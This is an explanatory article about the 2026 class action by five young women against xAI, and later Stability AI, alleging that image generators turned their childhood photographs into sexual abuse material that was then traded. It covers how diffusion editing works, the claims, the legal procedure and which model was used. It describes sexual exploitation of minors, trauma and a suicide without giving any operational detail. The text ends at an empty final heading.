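# The Tennessee teenagers' lawsuit against xAI over AI-generated sexual images of minors

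## The companies, the product and the stages of a class action

Three plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them still minors, filed *Jane Doe 1 et al. v. X.AI Corp.* under pseudonyms on 16 March 2026 in the federal trial court in San Jose, California. The defendant is xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded and that makes the chatbot Grok. The plaintiffs allege that someone known to one of them used xAI's image-generating model to turn ordinary photographs of them into child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which US federal statutes call "child pornography") and then traded it online. That person is not a defendant in the lawsuit.

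The suit is a proposed class action, which means the plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of a larger group and need a judge's permission to do so. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), their lawyers Vanessa Baehr-Jones, Annika Martin and colleagues define the group as everyone in the United States who had a real image of themselves as a minor altered by Grok into a sexualised picture or video in which they are recognisable. They estimate that the group includes "at least thousands" of people.

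The plaintiffs seek damages and an injunction to stop the alleged conduct. Dey reported for Reuters that they named no total, but the complaint cites Masha's Law (18 U.S.C. § 2255), which lets victims of listed child-exploitation crimes sue for either their proven losses or a flat $150,000. The lawyers describe the statute as offering that sum "per victim" but say they intend to seek it "per violation," which could be far more for anyone who appears in many images. Even at $150,000 per victim, a class of one thousand people would be claiming $150 million. The plaintiffs also seek punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant.

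On 7 July 2026 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of their two law firms, it added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. It also proposed separate nationwide classes against the two companies, each with a Tennessee subclass. Neither company commented for NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. The closest thing to a public reply from xAI's side is a post from before the suit, quoted in *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk's xAI* (Loller, 2026). In that post, on 14 January, X, the social network that xAI owns, said it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation".

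### xAI and its changing name

Musk started xAI in March 2023. Two years later it combined with X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also owned. Since then one group has run both the chatbot, Grok, and the network where Grok's account publicly answers users. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, six weeks before the Tennessee plaintiffs sued.

The business became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The March complaint names two older Nevada entities, X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC, and gives an address in Palo Alto, California. The company is now based in Austin, Texas. The case title keeps the old name, and "xAI" is the simplest label for the company at every date.

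### Grok, from text to "spicy" pictures

When xAI announced Grok on 3 November 2023, the chatbot could handle only text. The company advertised that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems refused. Grok gained the ability to generate images in August 2024 with Grok-2, which used Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs. On 9 December 2024, xAI released its own image model, code-named Aurora.

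In March 2025 Grok gained a function that let users upload a photograph, describe a change in ordinary words and get an altered version back. That function is at the centre of this dispute.

Grok Imagine, which generates images and video, was released on 28 July 2025, according to the plaintiffs. Musk announced on 4 August that all X Premium subscribers had access. Its "spicy" mode permits sexual content. An xAI employee wrote in a since-deleted July post that this mode "can do nudity"; the plaintiffs date the official announcement to 20 October. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that image generation on X opened to all users in December 2025. Large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children followed, and xAI began restricting the feature on 8 January 2026.

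Twenty days later the company announced an application programming interface (API) for Grok Imagine. An API lets another company's app send requests to a model and receive the results.

### How a photograph becomes a new picture

An image generator is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs a huge number of captioned pictures through the program and adjusts the weights until its output matches the captions well. The finished model stores the weights, not the pictures, though it can sometimes reproduce a training picture closely. The plaintiffs' lawyers are therefore imprecise when they describe a network "storing billions of files".

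Most image generators, Stable Diffusion among them, use a method called diffusion. With a photograph as the starting point, it runs roughly like this:

1. The user uploads the photograph and types a request, and the software converts both into numbers.
2. The program begins with random visual noise, like the static on an untuned television, or with the photograph under a heavy layer of such noise.
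3. It estimates which part of the noise does not belong in a picture that fits the request and the photograph, removes a little of it, and repeats this, often dozens of times.
4. The software converts the result into an ordinary image file and returns it. For video, the program works on a run of frames together so that the movement hangs together.

The program uses the photograph to guide every round, which is how a face or a background carries over into the new image. It fills in whatever the photograph does not show, using patterns it learned in training. A photograph of a clothed person does not show the body underneath, so a "nudify" app, which turns such a photograph into a fake nude, joins a real face to an invented body.

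Aurora works differently, if xAI's description of it as "autoregressive" is right. A model of that type builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. The distinction matters little for the lawsuit, because under either method the user supplies the photograph and the words and the program does the rest. The plaintiffs' lawyers conclude that the result is "in a technical sense, the model's own creation". They describe the steps fairly, but their conclusion is more contestable, since the picture would not exist without the user's photograph and request either, and the law has its own tests for who counts as the maker.

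### Hosted models and open-weight models

What a developer can see and stop depends heavily on whose computers run the model.

Grok Imagine is a hosted model, which means it runs on xAI's servers. The user's phone sends a photograph and a request to those servers over the internet, and they send back the finished picture. The same happens when someone uses the model through another company's app and sees only that app's name. The March complaint lists HeyGen, Invideo and three other businesses as customers of the API and alleges "on information and belief" that each of them uses xAI's servers. Lawyers use that phrase for something the plaintiff believes but does not know firsthand. The inference is reasonable, because a company that sells access to a model has good reason to keep the model's files on its own machines, where customers cannot copy them.

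A developer in this position can check requests and results, refuse some of them and cut off a customer, but it also takes on legal risk. If the plaintiffs are right about the servers, xAI's own machines made each image, held it at least briefly and sent it out. The plaintiffs base their accusations of production, possession and distribution on those acts.

Stability AI, by contrast, released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on a private computer and modify. NPR points out that users can remove a developer's restrictions from such a model much more easily, and that the developer generally can't see what they ask for. The case against Stability AI therefore concerns what the company built and released. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that the company released the first version knowing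 that the training data included CSAM, and later rolled back stronger safeguards after users complained. Under this theory, Stability AI could be liable even if its servers never handled an image of a plaintiff.

The March complaint overstates the contrast by alleging that xAI has not made Grok publicly available. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. However, both are language models, and the allegation matters for the image generator.

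### How a federal class action proceeds

A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs say happened and which laws they think the defendant broke. It is one side's account, and no court has tested it. Plaintiffs can replace it with an amended complaint, as the teenagers did in July.

The defendant then either answers the allegations or files a motion to dismiss. To decide that motion, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiffs a remedy. The judge does not have to accept the plaintiffs' legal conclusions, and the alleged facts must make the claim plausible, not merely conceivable. Plaintiffs who survive the motion still have to prove what happened.

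xAI has been on the losing end of this test as a plaintiff. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California threw out its suit because, even after one amendment, the company had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. That dismissal came without permission to try again. Other plaintiffs get a second chance. Judge Charles Breyer, who sits in the same federal district as the Tennessee case, first dismissed a proposed class action by authors against the software company Databricks and then, after they had amended it with new evidence, let it go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

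The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records and witnesses answer questions under oath. This stage could matter most for the Tennessee plaintiffs, because at present they can allege only on information and belief that xAI's machines handled their pictures. Server logs and licensing contracts would show whether they did.

At class certification, the judge decides whether the named plaintiffs may represent the group. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the group must be too large for everyone to join individually and must share common questions. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the group's, and they and their lawyers must be fit to represent it. If the class seeks money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. The plaintiffs list ten common questions, including whether xAI knew that Grok could make CSAM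 of real minors. They also ask for a class covering the injunction and, at the very least, one covering particular issues. If the judge certified no class, the named plaintiffs could still pursue their own claims.

A case that gets this far ends in a trial or a settlement. The plaintiffs want any trial to be before a jury. A settlement that binds a class needs the judge's approval.

As of early December 2026, the Tennessee case appears to be in its early stages. AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp*, a docket summary that runs to April, lists no answer or motion to dismiss from xAI. The latest reported filing is the amended complaint of 7 July, and there is no report of a ruling on whether the claims are legally sound or on the class. Another proposed class action over Grok's images is before Judge P. Casey Pitts in the same courthouse, and news about the two cases is easy to confuse. Law360's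 *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that Judge Pitts declined to pause that other case or move it to Texas.

### The thirteen counts

The March complaint contains thirteen counts. Each is a separate legal ground for holding xAI liable, and they fall into four groups.

| Group | Counts | What the plaintiffs accuse xAI of |
|---|---|---|
| Child-exploitation statutes | I–III | Knowingly producing CSAM with intent to distribute it, distributing it and possessing it; the plaintiffs sue over these crimes through Masha's Law |
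| Trafficking | IV | Profiting from a sex-trafficking venture that targeted minors |
| California statutes | V–VI | Using the plaintiffs' likenesses for commercial gain; unlawful and unfair business practices |
| Negligence-type claims | VII–XIII | Defective design (two counts), careless performance of a safety task, failure to report CSAM, negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress, public nuisance |

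The first group depends on what xAI knew, because the underlying crimes require a knowing act. The last group mostly depends less on the company's state of mind, though its label is only approximate. One design count is based on strict liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. Intentional infliction of distress, however, requires intent or something close to it. The reporting count relies on a federal duty to send suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house for such reports.

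Some counts depend on others. The "unlawful" half of the business-practices claim relies on the violations alleged in counts I to IV and would fail if they did, leaving only the "unfair" half. The amended complaint, as Lieff Cabraser describes it, again combines Masha's Law, the trafficking statute and state law.

### Timeline

- **3 November 2023:** xAI announces Grok as a text chatbot.
- **9 December 2024:** xAI releases Aurora, its own image model.
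- **March 2025:** Grok gains photo editing, and xAI combines with X.
- **28 July 2025:** Grok Imagine comes out, by the plaintiffs' dating.
- **Late December 2025:** Police in Tennessee arrest the alleged maker of the plaintiffs' images.
- **8 January 2026:** xAI begins to restrict image generation on X.
- **28 January 2026:** xAI announces the Grok Imagine API.
- **2 February 2026:** SpaceX acquires xAI.
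- **16 March 2026:** Three Tennessee plaintiffs sue xAI in San Jose.
- **7 July 2026:** The amended complaint adds two plaintiffs and Stability AI.
- **October 2026:** The former xAI becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence.

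## What the five plaintiffs say happened to them

Between them, the five plaintiffs accuse three people of using AI to turn ordinary photographs into CSAM and trading it with other people online. The three accused are a friend of Jane Doe 1 in Tennessee, the stepfather of Jane Doe 4 in Wyoming, and an adult relative of a classmate of Jane Doe 5 in Wisconsin.

| Plaintiff | State | Age | Alleged maker of the images |
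|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe 1 | Tennessee | A minor at the time of the events | A male friend |
| Jane Doe 2 | Tennessee | A minor when she sued in March 2026 | The same person |
| Jane Doe 3 | Tennessee | A minor when she sued in March 2026 | The same person |
| Jane Doe 4 | Wyoming | In her 20s; about 11 in the photograph | Her stepfather |
| Jane Doe 5 | Wisconsin | 14 in the photograph | A classmate's adult relative |

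News reports differ on how many of the plaintiffs are minors. Law360's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok's Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026) reports that three minors filed the original suit, while CyberScoop calls all five plaintiffs women. Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk's xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) counts two minors among the first three plaintiffs, which matches the March complaint. In that complaint, Does 2 and 3 sue through their guardians, but Doe 1 does not, and the complaint states only that she "was a minor during the operative time". Being an adult now does not rule out a claim, because membership in the proposed class depends on her age in the photograph.

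### Tennessee: the message, the server and the arrest

Around 6 December 2025, Jane Doe 1 opened an Instagram message from an anonymous account. The sender told her that someone she knew had generated "pics" of her and put them on Discord, a chat service. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, the sender decided to warn her after seeing how explicit the files were, and then sent her copies.

At least four pictures and one video showed her real face in places she knew, but in sexual poses. She knew they were fake because she had never done those things, but she says she could not have told by looking. She also recognised the original photographs, including a homecoming photograph, a yearbook portrait and a picture taken with her family. The plaintiffs allege that the person who made the images had befriended her and used her trust to get her to send him photographs of herself.

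The sender then gave her a link to the Discord server, which held images and videos of at least 18 other girls. Doe 1 recognised many of them from her school, and the pictures seemed to come from social media. The Associated Press' *Tenn. teenagers sue Musk's xAI claiming image-generator made sexually explicit images* reports that he made explicit images of all 18 and that two of them are Does 2 and 3. The March complaint alleges neither. It says that the server contained pictures of 18 girls, and separately that the anonymous sender showed Doe 1 altered images of at least two others. Similarly, MLex's *Teens file amended US claims alleging Grok made sexual images of them* (2026) summarises the July complaint as alleging that one person compiled images of high school girls and altered some of them. The number of girls in Tennessee with a claim like Doe 1's could therefore be well below 19.

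Doe 1 began alerting the other girls and their families, and local police opened an investigation. In late December, about three weeks after the first message, police arrested the alleged maker and searched his phone. The complaint calls him only "the perpetrator" and mentions no specific charge. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a plea, trial or sentence. A guilty plea with an agreed statement of facts could have settled how he made the images. Without one, the plaintiffs depend heavily on what investigators told their families.

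Does 2 and 3 learned on about 12 February 2026 that they were victims. Police told Doe 2 and her mother that he had altered at least two photographs of her. Using the officers' description of one, she found what seemed to be the original among her Instagram posts. Doe 3 and her mother were told that his phone held at least one altered image of her.

The dates on which he made the images are partly guesswork. For Doe 2, the lawyers can place it between the photograph, taken that autumn, and the arrest in late December. For Does 1 and 3, they begin the range on 28 July 2025, the day xAI released Grok Imagine, which assumes that Grok made the images. The police told Doe 2's mother that he had reached xAI's technology through another company's app, and the July complaint adds that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. Stability AI has since told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards".

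### How the files became currency

According to the complaint, the criminal investigator found that the alleged maker had uploaded Doe 1's files to the messaging app Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega. He offered them in Telegram group chats with hundreds of members in exchange for sexual images of other minors.

Barter spreads files much faster than goods, because a person who trades a file keeps it and the recipient can trade it again. If one person trades a file with ten people and each of them trades it with ten more, 111 people have it, though the original trader dealt with only ten of them. New material should also be worth more in trade than old, because nobody needs to trade for a file they already have. That gives traders a reason to make new images, and an image generator lets them do so from any child's photograph.

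The exchange also harms children outside the lawsuit. If the investigator is right, images of Doe 1 were traded for images of other minors, some of which may record real abuse.

It is much harder to say how far the plaintiffs' own files have spread. The complaint says that the group chats had hundreds of users and that Doe 1's files were "spread among hundreds of users". But a member of a chat may never have received her files, and someone outside it may have got them from a later trade. The evidence is thinner still for the other two. The complaint says that he traded the files of all three plaintiffs, but the investigator's account in it concerns Doe 1's. For Doe 3, it gives no specific facts about distribution beyond an image on a phone. The phone and the Telegram and Mega accounts could show which files he sent, and perhaps to whom, but not what the recipients did next.

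The plaintiffs predict that the trading will "almost certainly continue". That is a reasonable prediction, because barter leaves copies with other people and the arrest put only one person's copies in police hands.

### Wyoming: thousands of images from one photograph

Jane Doe 4's case differs from the Tennessee cases in scale and in her relationship to the alleged maker. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph of her, taken when she was about 11, and then traded them online. She is now in her 20s, but the images show her as a child.

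The number of images could affect damages as well as harm. If a court applied the $150,000 under Masha's Law to each image instead of once per victim, 7,000 images would come to $1.05 billion for one plaintiff.

Doe 4 arrived at her parents' house one day to find the street full of state and local police, according to the opening of an August Washington Post report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1643* (2026). The database's editors keep the chronology vague because exact dates could make it easier to identify her.

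Investigators searched the stepfather's devices and charged him with child-exploitation offences. He died by suicide two days later. NPR counts the two days from the search and the charges, CyberScoop from his arrest, and Engadget's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* from the search. He died before a criminal court could test the evidence against him, so the civil case may now be the only one in which a court examines how he made the images. xAI had sent NCMEC a report relating to Doe 4 in February, and the plaintiffs dispute whether it was adequate.

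Annika Martin, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told NPR that police had told Doe 4 that the man, now dead, chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other AI models. This account is third-hand, but if his devices kept a record of what he tried with other models, it would be quite easy to check.

### Wisconsin: a graduation photograph

An adult male relative of one of Jane Doe 5's classmates allegedly used Grok to generate CSAM from a photograph of her at her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14. CyberScoop reports that he traded and shared the images and was arrested and charged, but that much of the material is still online. According to the amended complaint, it is "impossible to know" how many people now have it.

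Her case shows how little a family can do in advance. Her mother, in a statement that Lieff Cabraser published, calls the graduation picture "completely innocuous". Doe 1 had sent her friend some of her pictures, which a cautious parent might advise against. Neither Doe 4 nor Doe 5 is said to have done this, and Doe 4's stepfather could photograph her at home.

### The harms the plaintiffs describe

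The plaintiffs' emotional-distress counts depend on their descriptions of harm, as does their claim under Masha's Law, which gives a remedy only to victims who suffer "personal injury".

All five describe anxiety about who has seen the files. Doe 1 has trouble eating and sleeping and has recurring nightmares. Going to school became so hard that she asked for academic support and special accommodations. Doe 2 sought medical help because she could not sleep. She began to isolate herself and avoid her school campus, and she fears retaliation for taking part in the criminal investigation. Doe 3 describes constant stress and a fear that someone will recognise her face. Doe 4 reports self-loathing, depression and suicidal thoughts, which she had to cope with while helping her mother through her stepfather's death.

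The school accommodations and the clinic visit about sleeplessness will be easier to prove than the other harms, because schools and clinics keep records. The claims of damaged reputation have less support so far. The March complaint makes this claim for all three Tennessee plaintiffs because the images look real, but its account of them does not describe anyone mistaking an image for a real one and treating the girl differently. Doe 2 reasonably fears that college admissions officers will find the pictures and believe them, but this has not happened yet.

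xAI could also argue about which harms are its responsibility. A girl may be distressed because the image exists, because a friend or a stepfather betrayed her, or because strangers are trading it. The alleged makers did the betraying and much of the trading. The plaintiffs' answer is that there would have been nothing to trade without the model. That is a strong answer for images that only an AI system could have produced so easily, but it does not by itself tell a jury how to divide the damages, least of all for Doe 4, whose family also lost one of its members.

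The Tennessee plaintiffs do not know who the anonymous Instagram user is, but they think it may be a fellow student. If so, others at the school may have seen the files too.

A Louisiana case shows what can happen when classmates are known to have seen such images. Fortune (2025) reported on a 13-year-old girl whose schoolmates passed around AI-generated nude images of her while the principal doubted that the pictures existed. At the end of the school day, she saw a classmate on the bus showing one to a friend, and she attacked a boy. The school expelled her for more than ten weeks and sent her to an alternative school. She said the boy she suspected of making the images was not sent there. The sheriff's department later charged two boys accused of sharing the images and did not charge her. One case cannot show how common such harm is, but this girl lost part of her schooling because of how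 others handled the images, a harm the Tennessee complaint only anticipates.

### Being found, and being notified

The plaintiffs fear being stalked because the files on the Discord server apparently carried the girls' real first names and the name of their school. A stranger with a girl's picture, first name and school would not need much more to find her, even if they knew the picture was fake.

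The last harm comes from a national database meant to help victims. Police told the three Tennessee plaintiffs that the database, which NCMEC manages, now contains digital identifiers of their files. Such an identifier is normally a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. When investigators seize a computer in an unrelated case, they can compare the hashes of its files with those in the database and recognise a known image without having to identify the person in it again.

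According to the complaint, NCMEC will notify the plaintiffs every time one of their files turns up in a criminal case or investigation, so they expect to receive notices on and off for the rest of their lives. Each notice would mean that another suspect had the images. The notices might help the plaintiffs show how widely the files had spread, which they cannot do now, but each one would also remind them of what happened.

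The database will also miss many images, because it can lead to a notice only if police seize a copy and check it. A new image made from the same photograph would have a different code, so investigators could not use the code to match it to the old one. The plaintiffs call the trading that police never detect "perhaps even more distressing" than the notices. Doe 1 also worries that the person who made the first images may be making more.

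## Which company's model made the Tennessee images

Jane Does 4 and 5 allege that the men who altered their photographs used Grok itself. The three Tennessee plaintiffs have more to prove, because Jane Doe 1's friend, whom police arrested in late December 2025, allegedly used another company's app. Their claims against xAI depend on showing that the app used xAI's model to make the pictures. If it used a different model, proving that xAI designed Grok recklessly would not help these three, though Does 4 and 5 could still pursue their own claims.

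### An app without a name

The plaintiffs' lawyers have not publicly named the app. In the *Class Action Complaint* they call it "an application on his phone" and a "cut-out or middleman". News reports conflict on whether the friend used Grok. According to KUOW's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, he did not use the Grok chatbot or X. 512 Pixels' *Tennessee Teenagers Suing xAI After Grok Used Their Images to Make CSAM* quotes a Washington Post report that police alleged he had used "Grok, xAI's chatbot".

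KUOW's version fits the complaint better. If he had used xAI's own app, the lawyers would not have needed a theory about middlemen, because direct use would have been much easier to allege.

The plaintiffs offer two reasons why xAI would want middlemen. Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026), the law firm's page about the case, describes licensing as an additional source of profit. The plaintiffs also argue that xAI could "attempt to outsource the liability" to companies that are often abroad. Both are plausible motives for licensing in general, but the March complaint contains no specific fact suggesting that anyone at xAI had heard of this particular app.

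### The argument in March

The lawyers reach xAI in five steps, and they mark three of them as made on information and belief.

| Step | Paragraph of the complaint | Support the lawyers give |
|---|---|---|
| Police identified the tool as xAI | 93 | What officers told Doe 2's mother |
| The app relied on Grok | 94 | None beyond the police statement |
| The app's owner had a licence from xAI or had otherwise bought access | 95 | Information and belief |
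| xAI's servers produce every Grok image, including those that users request through other apps | 96 | Information and belief, with a general argument in paragraph 66 |
| xAI therefore held the plaintiffs' files and sent them to the friend | 76 | Information and belief |

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is second-hand: an officer told a mother, who told the lawyers. That is enough for a complaint, but at trial the lawyers would need the officer or the records behind the statement. According to the Post report that 512 Pixels quotes, the mother recalls hearing the name of a company she did not know, so she probably did not supply the name herself.

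The officer might have guessed. The police seem to have spoken to the family in February 2026, after weeks of news about Grok undressing people, when Grok was the obvious guess. But someone repeating the news would more likely have said "Grok" than "xAI", and the police had the friend's phone. How they knew matters a great deal. A claim in an app store listing that the app runs on Grok would be weak evidence, because the seller of a dubious app can claim to use any model. A reply from xAI to a formal demand for records would be close to conclusive.

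The police statement also appears in the part of the complaint about Doe 2. In the next paragraph, the lawyers apply it to the images of all three plaintiffs without explaining why. They write that "the AI tools/Grok" altered Doe 3's picture, which suggests they had not settled on whether the tool was Grok. The friend may well have used one app for everything, but Doe 1's files include a video, which many apps can't make.

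xAI's model could have made the images even if xAI never licensed it directly to the app. The app could have reached Grok through a reseller, in which case xAI might never have known the app's name, or through ordinary user accounts without xAI's agreement. Either route would weaken the accusation that xAI knowingly sold the app access for an unlawful purpose.

The claim about servers is the best supported of the three that the lawyers make on information and belief, because xAI has an obvious interest in keeping the files of a proprietary model to itself. But the lawyers overstate it when they say that any image or video from Grok requires xAI's servers. Microsoft has offered Grok 3, one of xAI's language models, from its own data centres since May 2025, so xAI sometimes lets a large partner run its models. There is no sign that xAI did so with its image generator in 2025, and a small phone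 app would be an unlikely partner.

In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed allegations of this kind, made on information and belief, when the defendant holds the relevant facts or when the facts the plaintiffs have make the inference plausible. That rule fits the allegations about xAI's server arrangements well, but it fits those about which app was used less well, because the best evidence of the app is on a phone that the police searched.

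### A product that came too late

The complaint's only concrete example of xAI licensing its image generator is the Grok Imagine API, which the company announced on 28 January 2026. Doe 1 saw her files more than seven weeks earlier, on about 6 December 2025, and police arrested her friend before the end of that month. So he cannot have used an app that first gained access to the generator when the API went on sale.

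The plaintiffs do not accuse any of the five customers in xAI's announcement (HeyGen, Fal, ComfyUI, Invideo and Flora) of supplying the friend's app. The lawyers describe all five as platforms "built off Grok", which is wrong for at least four. HeyGen and Invideo are older than xAI, Fal sells access to models from many developers, and ComfyUI began as a program for running Stable Diffusion. The error matters because an app that offers several models can "rely on Grok" for some of its pictures and on a competitor for others. If the friend's app offered several models, evidence that it had access to Grok would not show which model made a particular file.

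xAI did sell image generation to other developers before 2026. In March 2025 it added a model called grok-2-image to its API. A developer's software sent a written description and received a picture. It appears to have had no function for submitting a photograph and getting back an altered version, which is what the plaintiffs describe. Grok itself could edit photographs from March 2025, but xAI offered that to its own users, through its own apps and X.

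The March theory could still be true. Companies often let selected customers test a product before its launch, and xAI named five customers on the day of the announcement, so some of them had probably been using the API already. An early tester might have powered the friend's app or resold access to whoever ran it. The app might also have passed his requests to the consumer version of Grok. The plaintiffs would need to allege one of these, ideally with a date. So far they do not seem to have publicly identified any xAI product that an outside app could have used to edit a photograph in the autumn of 2025.

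### The change in July

The amended complaint, filed in July, added Stability AI as a second possible source. According to a new sentence quoted by NPR, the app on the friend's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". The corresponding sentence in March had referred to Grok's "image- and video-producing tools". The new wording does not account for Doe 1's video, but it does not rule out Stability AI as the source, because the company has offered a model that animates still pictures, Stable Video Diffusion, since November 2023.

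Does 1 to 3 are probably still suing xAI, though this is not entirely clear. NPR describes the sentence about Stability AI as an addition, and the proposed Tennessee subclass against xAI would have no representative unless at least one of the original three kept her claim. But in announcing the amended complaint, Lieff Cabraser states that Grok produced the images of Does 4 and 5 and does not say this about the Tennessee images.

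The plaintiffs can sue both companies over the same pictures without contradicting themselves. The app may have used both models, or the lawyers may not know which one it used. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets plaintiffs plead alternative and even inconsistent versions of events. The change still weakens their position, because a defendant can usually show the jury what the earlier complaint said. Stability AI could point out that in March the same lawyers attributed the same files to Grok as fact, without the words "on information and belief".

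The plaintiffs will also have to keep their theories against xAI and Stability AI separate, since xAI allegedly produced images on its own servers and Stability AI allegedly published a model that somebody else ran. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), a copyright case in the same federal district, artists sued Stability AI and two other companies together. The judge dismissed most of their first complaint and told them to explain how each defendant had separately violated their rights. After they did, he let much of the case continue.

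Of the two theories, the one involving an open-weight model fits an app like this better. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several popular nudify websites in 2024, in *People v. Sol Ecom*. The *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that such sites and apps work by exploiting open-source image models, and that the defendants' sites together drew hundreds of millions of visits in a year. Sellers have a business reason to download a model, because no supplier can then read the requests and cut off the service.

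But an open-weight model may not have been Stability AI's. By late 2025, app developers could also choose Black Forest Labs' Flux or Alibaba's Qwen-Image, among others. The general pattern makes it less likely that the model was Grok, but doesn't establish that it was Stable Diffusion. The police statement is still some evidence that the model was xAI's.

### The case against Stability AI

The plaintiffs make two main accusations against Stability AI. The first is that it released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 knowing that the training data included CSAM.

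There is good evidence that the data included CSAM. Stability AI had drawn on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web. In a study published in December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found over 3,200 entries in the list that he suspected led to CSAM, and outside experts and matching tools confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024.

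The evidence of what the company knew is weaker. Thiel's study came out sixteen months after the release, so it cannot by itself show what Stability AI knew in August 2022. There had been more general warnings. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues reported that a smaller predecessor of the list contained pornography and images of rape. A careful developer would have checked the data more closely after that report, but being aware of the report would not have meant knowing that the data contained CSAM.

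It is also uncertain how much those entries contributed to what the model could do. They made up less than one in a million of the whole. An image generator can combine things it learned separately, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and legal pornography may be able to produce CSAM without having been trained on any. Thiel acknowledged this, though he thought the abuse images probably had some influence.

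The second accusation addresses this problem more directly because it concerns sexual content as a whole. Version 1.0 came with a classifier, a separate program meant to block explicit results. For version 2, in November 2022, Stability AI also filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, a deeper safeguard because it leaves the model far less explicit material to learn from. Some users were furious, and one called the change "censorship", according to a Verge report that NPR cites. The plaintiffs allege that the company then gave in and loosened the restrictions, and that a wave of nudify apps followed.

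Annika Martin, one of the teenagers' lawyers, told NPR that Stability AI "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose not to, for profit. If that is right, the history is damaging, because a company that once released a safer version will find it hard to argue that nothing safer was possible.

A study by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere gives the accusation some support. According to NPR's summary, version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. People often used a later model for explicit content, which made up a larger share of its output than of version 2's. One would expect this pattern if the filter had worked and driven users away, but it does not establish the company's motive. Version 2 had also made it harder to imitate named artists, which annoyed a different group of users,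 so the filter may explain only part of its unpopularity.

When Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022, it gave another reason for loosening the filter. It said the old filter had been too aggressive and had thrown out many harmless pictures of people, and that the new one would still remove adult content. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if internal messages showed that the company expected or wanted the looser filter to bring explicit content back.

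The accounts of the amended complaint also differ on when the rollback happened. Lieff Cabraser places it in the "next release", which would be version 2.1 if the phrase is exact. NPR refers to the company's "more recent releases", which could mean models from 2023 or later.

The version of the model affects whether Stability AI's later rollback could have harmed the Tennessee plaintiffs. The first generation of Stable Diffusion was already on countless private computers when version 2 appeared, and people kept using it. Runway, which had worked on the model with Stability AI, published one of its most popular versions, 1.5, in October 2022 rather than Stability AI doing so. If the friend's app ran on a first-generation model, it would have worked just as well had Stability AI kept every restriction in version 2. The rollback can have harmed the plaintiffs only if the app used a later model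 or something derived from one.

### What a developer can do about a downloaded model

Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority for it is "categorically wrong", and that it works with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen its safeguards. More specifically, it could point out in its defence that nobody at the company could have seen the friend's requests, refused them or closed his account, and that it cannot recall a file that strangers have copied.

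That answer is very strong for what happened in the autumn of 2025, but much weaker for decisions the company made before publication, when it still controlled everything. The plaintiffs seem to have these decisions in mind when they refer, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes, to "appropriate model-level safeguards", meaning limits within the model itself. If anything, a developer should be more careful before releasing a model because it cannot take the model back.

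Stability AI could reply that the licence for the first version of Stable Diffusion forbade using it to exploit or harm minors. But a licence doesn't stop an anonymous seller of nudify apps, who ignores its terms and whom the licensor can't find.

A better reply is that other people may have changed the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on pictures they choose, and hobbyists made many of the versions in circulation. The app may have run on a version to which someone else had added abilities that Stability AI left out. A court would then have to decide how far the original developer is responsible for other people's changes, which is harder than deciding whether it is responsible for its own model.

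### If the plaintiffs cannot tell which model it was

The evidence might never show which company's model made the images. California has a doctrine for a version of this problem, from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and one of them hit the plaintiff in the eye. Because the plaintiff could not tell which hunter had hit him, the state's supreme court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his.

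The Tennessee plaintiffs could try the same argument, but it would not help them much. Both hunters were defendants, whereas the model here may have come from a company that nobody has sued. The argument also fits poorly with their claims under Masha's Law, because each claim depends on a crime that a particular defendant knowingly committed. The court would first have to decide that California law applies to injuries in Tennessee.

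### Records that could settle it

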